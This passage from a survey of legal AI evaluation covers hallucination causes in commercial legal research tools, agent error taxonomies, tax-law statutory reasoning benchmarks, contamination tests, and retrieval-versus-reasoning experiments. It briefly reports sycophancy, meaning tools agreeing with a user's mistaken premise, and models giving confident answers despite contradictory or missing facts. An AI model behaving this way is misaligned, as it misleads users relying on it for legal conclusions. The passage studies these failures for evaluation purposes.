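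- **Reasoning error** covers elementary mistakes in reading or reasoning from a source. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized users' rights in digital content they created in the game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.
- **Sycophancy** means agreeing with a user's mistaken premise.

The published table gives each cause as a share of a tool's hallucinated answers. Multiplying that share by the tool's hallucination rate gives the cause's share of all queries. For reasoning errors in Lexis+ AI, the calculation is 0.28 × 34/202, or about 4.7%. The table below shows the share of hallucinated answers, with the share of all queries in parentheses.

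| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% (7.9%) | 20% (6.5%) | 34% (5.7%) |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% (6.4%) | 23% (7.5%) | 34% (5.7%) |
| Reasoning error | 28% (4.7%) | 61% (19.9%) | 49% (8.2%) |
| Sycophancy | 6% (1.0%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (0.5%) |

As a share of all queries, naive retrieval contributed to hallucinations at similar rates in all three tools, between about 6% and 8%, although the first figures made Westlaw's search step look more than twice as good as that of Lexis+ AI. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI differed much more in reasoning errors, which contributed to hallucinations in about one in five Westlaw answers and one in 21 Lexis+ AI answers. In this sample, Westlaw's extra hallucinations came mostly from how the model used its sources.

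The figures are rough. The 28% for Lexis+ AI represents only nine or ten answers, so classifying a few answers differently would change it noticeably. An answer can also have more than one cause of error, so the Lexis+ AI column adds up to 119%. Adding the shares would not show how many hallucinations a perfect search step would prevent, because some of those answers also had another fault.

The researchers inferred the cause of each error by comparing the answer with the tool's list of retrieved documents, but they did not have the retrieved passages. In the tax court example, the excerpt may have omitted that the case concerned tax, or the model may have failed to use that information. The first would be a retrieval error and the second a reasoning error, but the table classifies both as inapplicable authority.

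If every case of inapplicable authority was really a reasoning error, and none overlapped with the reasoning errors already counted, reasoning contributed to hallucinations on at most 11% of queries for Lexis+ AI, 27% for Westlaw and 14% for Ask Practical Law AI. If none were reasoning errors, the figures stay at 5%, 20% and 8%. Westlaw's tool has the highest rate either way, but for the other two, the table doesn't show whether retrieval or reasoning was the larger problem.

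Retrieval can depend on legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. The search probably failed because the tool had not identified the legal issue first.

The table also provides little information about statutes in particular. Nine of the ten Westlaw hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues print concern what a court decided or how one case treated another. One is a claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court's decision in *Millbrook*, which no state court can do. Two of the four printed Ask Practical Law AI examples involve the text of a statute or rule, including the Tort Claims Act answer discussed earlier, but the printed examples are not a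 random sample. Because the table does not separate statutory questions from the rest, Westlaw's 61% does not measure the share of statutory errors caused by bad reasoning.

### Legal errors and process errors in agents

Newer legal tools often work as agents, in which the model plans several steps, calls tools such as a statute search, and uses the results to decide what to do next. An agent can go wrong at any step, and a grade for the final answer does not show where. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,414 questions on Chinese law that grades the whole record of an agent's work.

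Their scheme has 27 types of error in two layers. The substantive layer covers mistakes about the law and its application, such as a nonexistent article, a wrong deadline or an omitted exception. The procedural layer covers mistakes in how the agent worked. ("Procedural" here refers to the agent's process. Mistakes about court procedure belong to the substantive layer.) Three of the procedural errors are especially relevant to statutes:

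- **Premature closure:** the agent settles on a conclusion too early and uses its later reasoning only to justify it. For example, it chooses a criminal charge before reading all the facts, then cites only the provisions that support that charge.
- **Step skip:** the agent merges steps that need separate analysis or jumps from the facts to a judgment. It might hold a defendant fully liable without identifying what the law requires for liability.
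- **Self-contradiction:** the agent reaches inconsistent conclusions, for example by calling a contract valid and later calling it voidable.

An answer that states its conclusion first counts as premature closure only if the record also shows that the agent failed to consider alternatives.

In the appeal example, the missed 60-day rule would be an omitted exception, which is a substantive error. If the record showed that the agent found the 30-day provision and stopped without considering who the parties were, the answer would also involve premature closure. A possible remedy would then be to require the agent to look for exceptions before answering.

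Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro using ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, had the lowest overall error rate, but 89.0% of its runs still contained at least one error. Every combination made substantive errors in at least 87.5% of runs, while the share of runs with procedural errors ranged from 46.2% to 93.1% across combinations.

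The reasoning behind correct final answers was often faulty. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct responses contained a substantive error and 37% a procedural one. GPT-5.4 with ReAct had procedural errors in only 8% of its correct responses but substantive errors in 61%. The absence of procedural errors was therefore weak evidence that the agent had stated the law correctly.

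These rates come from questions chosen to be hard. For the fixed-answer questions taken from existing benchmarks, the researchers kept only those that six other models had answered wrongly on all four attempts. A language model also did the grading, using a checklist for each question, and legal experts agreed with 86.9% of its decisions in a sample. That is good agreement on single decisions, but the headline figures count a response as faulty after a single flag. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 3% of items and each response had 19 independent items, one for each type of substantive error. The share of error-free responses with at least one false flag would be:

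1 − 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 44%

The published agreement figure does not separate false flags from missed errors, so the 68% could be considerably too high.

The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether errors cluster within an answer. Zhou and colleagues divided the rate at which two errors occurred together by the rate expected if they were independent. The ratio was 2.82 for wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal. This may be because one mistake makes the other more likely, but the mix of questions could also produce much of the effect. If both errors could occur only in the 40% of questions that involve court procedure, and were independent within those questions, the ratio would still be 1/0.4, or 2.5.

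An agent might omit an exception because its search never found it or because it misread the text. Both errors get the same substantive label, so the two layers do not correspond to retrieval and reasoning. The benchmark has separate labels for calling a tool incorrectly and for misreading what a tool returned, which help when the record is complete. A lawyer using a commercial product usually sees only the answer and its links, which makes much of this scheme more useful to developers.

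### Measuring legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should measure something else: whether the cited authority entitles the tool to make its claim. They call this legal warrant and define it as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if its source:

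- exists
- supports the claim
- applies in that context
- is current on the relevant date
- has the legal status the tool gives it, such as binding precedent.

Only consequential claims need this check, meaning those that could change what a user does if they were false. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if it would need a citation in a memorandum or brief.

The evaluator then labels how well the source supports the claim. Support can be direct, inferential or partial. Other labels cover sources that contradict the claim, do not address it or do not legally apply, and cases where the law is unsettled. The inferential label matters for statutes because a conclusion may depend on a definition or cross-reference, so no single sentence states it. A checker that accepted only direct statements would reject many sound statutory arguments.

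In the appeal example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives only partial support because it covers ordinary civil appeals, and the answer applied it to an appeal involving a federal agency. The same answer and citation would have been warranted if the opponent had been a private company.

A separate set of labels covers how the tool should respond. It can answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to file a claim over a broken heater but does not give a location. The tool should explain the usual steps for requesting repairs and ask where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. Stating a general 30-day deadline would be unwarranted, and refusing to discuss housing law would withhold information the tool can safely give.

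To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each: a default rule with a real source, a broad refusal and a properly limited answer. They extracted 42 pairs of claims and authorities from the 18 answers. All 18 passed the checks for whether the source existed and was on topic, but five of the six default answers made a claim without warrant, and all six refusals failed to give help that the law would have supported. Seven of the 18 answers were appropriate.

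The pilot shows that a citation check can miss these failures, but not how often they occur, because the researchers wrote the answers themselves to illustrate the differences and did not test any deployed model. They acknowledge this limit and say that their proposal would be less urgent if warrant labels rarely changed the evaluation of real systems. Annotation also takes significant time, which they estimate at 10 to 20 minutes per question in a narrow area of law, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult questions.

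Warrant labels identify what is wrong with a claim more precisely than a single hallucination rate does, and they can suggest where to look for the cause. For example, if a tool's performance drops sharply after a statute is amended, the problem is probably how it records dates. But a label describes only the finished claim, so it can't always identify the step that failed. The 30-day answer has partial support whether the search step failed to retrieve Rule 4(a)(1)(B) or the model didn't use it, and only the retrieved passages can show which happened.

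## Testing whether a model can apply a statute it has been given

Researchers can remove the search step by putting the statute and the facts in the prompt and asking for the answer. A wrong answer is then a reasoning error, if the supplied text is complete and the answer key is right. Some widely used versions of the test have had incomplete text or errors in the answer key.

Most of these experiments use US tax law. Tax statutes combine definitions, exceptions, cross-references and arithmetic, and a question about tax owed has one right answer to the dollar.

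### SARA and a worked tax case

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced the most widely used test, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA). SARA uses nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code on tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions and unemployment tax. The researchers removed highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure the remaining sections referred only to one another.

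SARA has 276 entailment questions, which ask whether a statement (for example, that a given subsection applies to Alice in 2018) follows from the facts and the statute. The researchers wrote them in pairs, one where a subsection applies and one where it does not, so guessing scores about 50%. Another 100 cases ask how much tax someone owes.

The simplified text is still complicated. Fifty provisions contain an exception or a substitution, such as an instruction to replace "$600" with "$750" when applying two earlier paragraphs to certain unmarried people. Thirty-four refer explicitly to another section, and 44 do so implicitly, for example by using the term "taxable income", which a different section defines.

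*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) includes one of the tax cases. Alice and Bob married on February 3, 2017. Alice earned $39,212 that year, Bob had no income, and they file separately. The question is how much tax Alice owes for 2017.

| Step | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marital status | § 7703 looks to the end of the year | Alice is married |
| 2. Rate schedule | § 1(d) covers married people who file separately | This schedule applies in step 6 |
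| 3. Standard deduction | § 63(c) allows $3,000 | $36,212 remains |
| 4. Alice's exemption | § 151 allows $2,000 | $34,212 remains |
| 5. Bob's exemption | § 151(b) allows Alice another $2,000 if they do not file jointly and Bob has no income and is nobody's dependent | $32,212 is taxable |
| 6. Tax | $2,767.50 plus 28% of the amount over $18,450 | $6,620.86, or $6,621 |

This matches SARA's answer. A real taxpayer would have owed a different amount in 2017, because the simplified statute leaves out adjustments for inflation.

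The fifth step is easy to miss. A model that overlooked Bob's exemption would tax $34,212 and arrive at $7,181, about 8.5% too high. Under many published SARA scores, any answer within 10% of the right one counts as correct, including $7,181. A high score at that tolerance is therefore weak evidence that a model applied every provision.

The language models of 2020 did little better than guessing. The best reached 55% on entailment, and scores hardly changed when Holzenberger and colleagues removed the statute from the input, so the models were not using it. The researchers also translated the statute and the cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, which answered every question correctly.

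### Statutes that no model has seen

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the strongest GPT-3 model then available on 100 of the entailment questions. The model scored 71% with the best of the prompts tested. In one case, Alice had married Bob's father, and the model had to decide whether she fell under the paragraph on a "father or mother, or an ancestor of either". It correctly identified her as Bob's stepmother but wrongly answered yes, even though the next paragraph in the prompt covered stepmothers.

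GPT-3 could also name the title and section of eight of SARA's nine provisions from their text alone, so some right answers might have come from memory of the tax code. To rule that out, Blair-Stanek and colleagues generated statutes from made-up words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and two other subsections define those terms in the same way. They then asked GPT-3 whether the subsection defining soultratessly applies to Alexis, who is a "portle", a kind of parkinse.

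It does not. GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but still answered yes. On statutes of this size it was right 78% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to about 70% when each term had three or four alternatives instead of two. In one set of 9,000 runs, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it said that a provision applied when it did not.

Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the score on the smallest statutes from 78% to 100%. Some of the earlier errors may therefore have come from uncertainty about what "applicable" meant in the question. On statutes with three alternatives per term and three levels of definition, the score with examples was still only 81%.

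These results are now history. In Wu and Xiao's 2026 test of redefined words, GPT-6-astra followed the supplied definition almost every time.

### Scores of newer models

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on SARA. The prompt contained the statute and an instruction to use only that text, even where it differed from the model's prior knowledge. A tax answer counted as correct only if it was right to the dollar. The last column of the table gives each model's range on a contamination quiz, explained below.

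| Model | Entailment | Exact tax amount | Contamination quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 81.3% | 90.5–92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 82.3% | 46.9–57.0% |
| o4-mini | 93.8% | 59.4% | 56.6–64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 69.8% | 55.7–61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 72.9% | 67.1–73.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 41.7% | 30.8–37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 10.4% | 24.5–29.0% |

Models with similar entailment scores can differ greatly in how well they calculate tax. GPT-4o is only about 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on entailment but 71 points behind on tax amounts. Many entailment questions depend on a single subsection, and a guess has an even chance of being right, whereas a model has to get every step right to reach an exact tax amount.

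How a model has to answer can matter as much as which model it is. Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting and asked for a short explanation before the number. Sadowski and Chudziak used its default setting and accepted only a number, which left it little room to work through the steps. GPT-5.2 came within 1% of the right amount in only 6.6% of their 91 SARA cases, and within 10% in 29.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answering without reasoning first, did even worse. GPT-5 mini, which reasons by default, came within 1% in 87.9% of cases.

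Three newer models do well at the looser tolerance. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) ran 96 SARA tax cases in November 2026 and accepted answers within about 10%. Haiku 5.5 got 91 right, Gemma 4 31B got 88 and GPT6 Luna got 87. The cases came from the copy of SARA in LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests. Under LegalBench's original scoring program, the same answers had earned each model only eight or nine passes. The program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713.

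Xiao and Cai found other faults that affect what such scores mean. For one entailment question, LegalBench supplies an excerpt that omits the tax rates needed for the answer. A model may therefore fail because it lacks the rates, or succeed because it has memorized them. In RuleArena Tax, a separate test that supplies filing instructions, the answer key did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative number. Correcting the key changed 27 of 300 answers. With the corrected key, GPT6 Luna scored 87%, Haiku 5.5 scored 75% and Gemma 4 31B scored 73%.

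Complete tax returns are much harder than SARA's cases. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tax year 2025 returns that accountants had written as test cases. Working directly from the taxpayer's information and the official instructions, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns without an error, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 40%. All three got about 83% or 84% of the individual lines right. A return counts as correct only if every line is right, and some lines depend on a chain of up to 30 earlier calculations.

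With web search, the share of perfect returns rose to 66% for GPT-6, 64% for Opus 5.5 and 48% for Fable 5.1. The improvement suggests that missing information caused some of the errors, so the scores without search do not measure reasoning alone. Tax forms are also easier to follow than statutes, because they set out the law in numbered steps.

### Whether the models had seen the test

SARA has been public since 2020, so its questions may be in the models' training data. Such contamination can raise a score without any improvement in reasoning. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for it with a multiple-choice quiz. Each item shows four versions of a SARA case and asks which one matches the dataset word for word, with "none of the provided options" as a fifth choice. One version is the original. In the other three, a language model has replaced a few words with synonyms, such as "additional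 taxpayer" for "other taxpayer".

Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the researchers first ran the quiz with no original among the options. They then put the original in positions the model seldom chose, and corrected for chance with the kappa formula described earlier. Suppose a model chose option B 10% of the time when the original was absent and 73% of the time when the original was there. Its score would be:

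(0.73 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 70%

A score of 70% measures how much more often the model picks the original than its habits would predict, not how much of SARA was in the training data. A capable model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally, as "equal to $0" is more common than "equivalent to $0". The researchers instructed the model that wrote the variants to avoid odd wording, but running the quiz on newly written, unpublished cases would be a better check.

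Models with higher quiz scores generally did better on SARA. Across the nine models with all three scores, quiz scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with results on entailment and a slightly higher one with results on tax amounts. Newer models may have seen more copies of SARA and also reason better, so the correlation does not show that memory raised their results.

Other evidence suggests that the models were not just recalling memorized tax amounts. GPT-5.2 had one of the higher quiz scores, yet it rarely gave the right amount in Sadowski and Chudziak's test, where it had little room to reason. It would not have needed that room to give an amount it had memorized. Sadowski and Chudziak also removed a necessary figure, such as the taxpayer's income, from 78 versions of the cases. Each of their six models gave an answer close to the original on at most 1.3% of these versions. Neither result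 rules out that the models had memorized yes-or-no answers, which would be easier to memorize than amounts.

### What happened when the numbers changed

Kordjamshidi and colleagues then built SARA+, a set of altered cases. In each case they changed numbers in the statute, numbers in the facts (by up to 30%), or both, and a Prolog program calculated the new answer. The table shows the results for the 100 entailment questions that need arithmetic and for the tax amounts.

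| Model | Entailment, original | Facts changed | Rules changed | Both changed | Tax amount, original | Tax amount, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 85% | 84% | 73% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| o1 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% | 49% | 34% |
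| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 42% | 32% |

GPT-5's entailment score fell by 25 points when both the rules and the facts changed, while GPT-4.1's did not fall. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the scores of leading models, and point out that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had low quiz scores. The entailment results support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

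One problem is that, in the sets with changed facts, the researchers wrote false statements by shifting the correct tax by about 1% to 5%. In Alice's case, a false statement might put her tax at $6,820 instead of $6,621, so a model has to calculate almost exactly to reject it. If the false statements in the original test were further from the truth, the new questions would be harder even for a model that had never seen SARA. This cannot explain the whole drop in scores, though, because scores fell by about as much on the set that changed only the rules and kept the original statements.

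The drops in score are also suspiciously uniform. Nine models scored 95% or more on the original questions, and all nine scored between 83% and 86% on both sets with a single change. Their quiz scores varied widely, so if memory were the main cause, their drops should have varied too. Perhaps the changed sets contain a group of ambiguous or wrongly marked questions that all capable models miss. The researchers checked the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. The solver-based results on the same data, covered in a later section, cannot test this explanation because the solver uses the same rules that produced the answer key.

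Contamination also doesn't explain which models fell further when both things changed. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the quiz than GPT-5.1 (60% to 63%, compared with 47% to 57%), but it stayed at 85% while GPT-5.1 dropped to 73%.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is odd for another reason. With both rules and facts changed, GPT-5 calculated 74% of tax amounts exactly and GPT-4.1 only 32%. Suppose half the statements in an entailment test are true, and a model accepts a stated amount only if its own calculation agrees. It would reject nearly all the false statements and accept the true ones it calculated correctly, which gives these expected scores:

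GPT-5: (1 + 0.74) / 2 = 87%

GPT-4.1: (1 + 0.32) / 2 = 66%

The actual scores were 73% and 84%, in the opposite order. The estimate is rough because the two tests use different cases, but a model that calculates much better should not be so much worse at checking a stated amount.

The tax amounts are better evidence because models don't have to reject false statements to get them right. Across all twelve models, accuracy fell by an average of about nine points when both rules and facts changed. GPT-4.1 lost ten points and GPT-5 lost six, even though GPT-4.1 was less contaminated. With roughly 100 cases in each set, a difference of a few points for one model could be due to chance.

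When the researchers paraphrased the facts in entailment questions without arithmetic, no model lost more than three points, and GPT-5.2 gained six. The models were therefore not relying on the exact wording, although they could still have recognized a reworded case.

Changing a statute's numbers also makes the prompt conflict with the real tax code, which models have probably seen far more often than SARA. A model that applies the rate it remembers will fail even if it has never seen a SARA question. The same conflict arises in legal work when a model is given an amended statute but remembers the old version.

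These models would probably score somewhat lower on unfamiliar law than they do on SARA. The nine-point average is a more reasonable estimate of the difference than GPT-5's 25 points, but even the average combines the effect of memory with that of any added difficulty in the new cases.

### Facts that are missing or contradictory

SARA's facts are consistent and each question has an answer, but clients often provide facts that conflict or leave something out. Sadowski and Chudziak tested six models on both problems. They gave each model the statute and told it to return no number if the facts did not determine the tax.

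Most models often declined to answer when a figure was missing, but the rate ranged from 27% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3.7-Plus frequently answered $0 instead, which a user could easily mistake for a real result.

Contradictions were a bigger problem. The researchers made 108 versions of the cases with a conflicting statement. In Alice's case, for example, they added that the couple files jointly but left in the statement that they file separately. The four models that were accurate on the original cases (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) each declined to answer no more than 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of cases, they gave roughly the same amount as before without indicating that anything was wrong. GPT-5 mini still put Alice's tax at $6,621.

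The same four models identified 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked in a separate prompt only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. GPT-5 mini correctly named the conflict over joint and separate filing. The models could therefore recognize most of the contradictions but seldom acted on them while calculating. The researchers did not record the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown.

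Sadowski and Chudziak turned this into a simple safeguard that withholds the answer whenever the response to the second prompt reports a contradiction. Across all six models, it raised the share of contradictory cases left unanswered to between 71% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. For the four accurate models, running the calculation three times and declining to answer when the results disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

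The check works much better for some facts than for others. The four accurate models caught at least 95% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts over dependents. Some of the conflicts over dependents are not contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who does not legally count as a dependent. The check is also a poor test of whether the facts are complete. On the original cases, which all have a definite answer in SARA, the models reported missing information 80% of the time on average.

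### Questions that need several provisions

SARA's tax cases need several provisions, but the test supplies all of them and the answer is only a number. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 226 questions on Korean law that require a written answer based on particular provisions. Of these, 55 need one provision, 125 need two and 46 need three.

One question concerns a person who forges an official certificate and another who buys it and uses it to look for a job. Article 225 of the Criminal Act sets a maximum of ten years in prison for forgery. Article 229 imposes the penalty for the original crime on the buyer without stating the number of years, so the answer for the buyer depends on both articles.

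GPT-4o drafted the questions, and Korean law graduates and students revised them. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether each draft needed all of its provisions to be answered. Only 24% of the drafts meant to need two provisions passed this check, and only 4% of those meant to need three. Other tests that count the provisions attached to a question, without checking that each is necessary, may overstate how many steps their questions require.

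A language model graded the answers, and scores are out of 100. GPT-4o scored 55.0 from memory and 36.5 when given the results of a single search, which mostly returned the wrong provisions. It scored highest, at 67.3, with PARSER, a method in which the model first drafts from memory the provisions it expects to find, and software then uses those drafts to search for the real text. With PARSER, the open models Qwen3-32B and EXAONE 3.5-32B scored 56.0 and 57.6.

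Even with PARSER, GPT-4o received exactly the right set of provisions for only 27% of the questions. The main comparison has no run that gives the models all the necessary provisions and nothing else. KoBLEX therefore shows that poor search results can make answers worse than answering from memory alone, but it does not show how well these models, all now outdated, reason through several provisions they have been given.

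### From a wrong amount to a false citation

If a tool wrongly concluded that Alice owed $7,181, its reasoning error would become a false citation only if it cited a source for the mistake. For example, it might cite § 151 for a rule that people who file separately can never claim an exemption for a spouse. SARA scores its tax cases only on the amount owed, so it does not measure how often reasoning errors lead to false citations.

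Entailment questions come closer to testing for hallucination because many name a subsection. GPT-3 misstated what a real provision covers when it placed a stepmother under the paragraph on parents. But the question had supplied the citation, so the result does not show which provision the model would have cited on its own.

A correct amount can also result from a misreading of the statute. Xiao and Cai found an example in DeonticBench, another collection that uses SARA cases. One of the programs it provides as reference solutions counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total of $4,000 was correct and the program passed. To detect such errors, a test would have to require the provision behind each step and check whether it supports that step.

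## Separating retrieval errors from reasoning errors by experiment

SARA's prompts contain all the law needed to answer each question, so its scores can't show how often a tool that also searches for the law fails because the search missed something. To tell whether a tool's errors come from search or reasoning, researchers change one part of the system and keep the rest the same.

Researchers can test every search method with every model on the same questions to see whether scores change more with the search method or with the model. They can also vary what the model reads, giving it no passage, the passage a search returned, or the gold passage, which human annotators marked as containing the law needed. Errors that remain with a complete gold passage can't come from the search step. Researchers can also supply only one of two provisions that a question needs and see whether the model abstains.

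### The case for retrieval

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, make the strongest case that retrieval is the larger problem. They split the Criminal Charge Book of Victoria, Australia, a reference work for judges, into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions on criminal law and procedure. They then paired each of three embedding models with each of two language models and compared the six resulting systems, using the same simple software and default settings for all of them.

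An answer counted as correct if it entailed the reference answer, and as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, whether or not those passages were relevant.

| Embedding model | Gold passage retrieved | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
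| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

With Kanon 2 Embedder, the systems averaged 94% correct, compared with 76.5% and 74% for the other two embedding models. This effect was about the same for both language models and would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The two language models differed by 1.6 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50).

The small number of remaining errors is the most persuasive part of the result. With Kanon 2 Embedder, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five wrong answers in 100 and GPT-5.2 gave seven, so at most that many could be reasoning errors. Switching to either of the other embedding models added 17 to 20 wrong answers.

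Better search also reduced unsupported content. On average, 4% of answers were ungrounded with Kanon 2 Embedder, compared with 10.75% with the other two embedders. Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-5.2, whose rate fell from an average of 15.5% to 3%, while Gemini's fell only from 6% to 5%.

*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) found that retrieving passages from the right act but mostly the wrong articles can be worse than retrieving nothing. With such passages, a model cited the right provision for 37.7% of questions, compared with 47.0% from memory and 70.3% when given the correct article. Plausible neighboring provisions apparently led the model away from answers it could give from memory. Irrelevance doesn't explain the drop, since the passages were on the right topic.

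### Limits of Legal RAG Bench

Butler and Butler chose a passage and then wrote a question that, as far as possible, could be answered from that passage alone. Their test therefore measures how well a system finds and uses one passage. It rarely requires a model to combine a rule with a definition and an exception from different places, as the Tort Claims Act example did.

Text Embedding 3 Large found the gold passage for 52 questions, but Gemini answered 77 correctly, so it answered at least 25 without that passage. Other retrieved passages may have contained the same law, or Gemini may have learned the answers in training.

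The 1.6-point difference is the gap between two models that were both at the frontier when Butler and Butler tested them, so it also doesn't measure how many errors come from reasoning. If both had misread the same ten questions, the gap would be zero. The embedding models differed by up to 34 points in how often they found the gold passage. Adding a weak language model to the experiment would probably have made the choice of language model look more important.

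The order in which Butler and Butler classify errors also affects the counts. They first label all ungrounded answers hallucinations, including correct ones. They then divide the remaining wrong answers into retrieval errors, where the gold passage was missing, and reasoning errors, where it was present. If a model receives the right passage, adds an invented condition and reaches the wrong result, that is a hallucination in their scheme but a reasoning error by the definition used here. Classifying hallucinations first also removes some wrong answers from the retrieval category, so it doesn't clearly bias the comparison toward either retrieval or reasoning errors.

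Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this, and they released the questions, code and results so that others can repeat the test. Independent replication would be valuable because their design choices affect how much search matters. For example, they deliberately made the questions share little vocabulary with the passages, which makes searching harder than it is for a lawyer who knows the technical term. GPT-5.2 also graded all the answers, including its own, although an internal review found its grading 99% accurate.

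For questions that one passage can answer, the experiment is still good evidence that retrieval failures cause most of the errors strong models make. Butler and Butler go further and conclude that such failures cause most hallucinations in legal tools now on the market, but they did not test any of those tools.

### Retrieving the version in force

A search can find the right section but return the wrong version of it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on German federal statutes. In one question, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap for such a company is €1.5 million, so a tool that applies today's text would wrongly hold the auditor liable for the full loss.

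Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions, and legal experts accepted 312. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments made after the tested models' training data ended. Another 113 each depend on one older provision, and 84 need several provisions, including at least one in an older version.

The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two RAG systems. Both RAG systems took the date from the question and searched only the text in force on that date. One ranked passages by their embeddings, while the other had the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often each model's legal conclusion was fully correct.

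| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Embeddings and date filter | Table of contents and date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| One older provision | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| One older provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| One older provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
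| Several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

When the models answered from memory, they often applied the law as it stood before the recent amendments. GPT-5.1's score of 40% overstates its knowledge of the law, because many questions have only two possible outcomes and none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. It never declined to answer, although the prompt included an instruction to decline when information was insufficient.

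The date filter accounts for part of the improvement, since accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed it on a subset of questions. Web search was much less reliable, and it was the only setting with a significant bias towards newer law. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. This is probably because web searches tend to return current versions of statutes, which would make the bias mostly a search problem.

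Prior and colleagues also compared questions about one older provision with questions about several. The average score for the conclusion was significantly lower with several provisions in only one of the twelve combinations of model and setting, GPT-5.2 with embeddings, where it fell from 0.73 to 0.60 (p = 0.048). They infer that current models can generally handle the reasoning once they have the right text.

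Even that one drop may not reflect worse reasoning. If no pairing had a real drop and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among twelve would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

GPT-5.2 also declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions that involved several provisions, compared with 11 of the 113 that involved only one. If those refusals scored zero, the averages without them are about 0.79 and 0.81. When the model answered, it reached the right conclusion about as often on both kinds of question.

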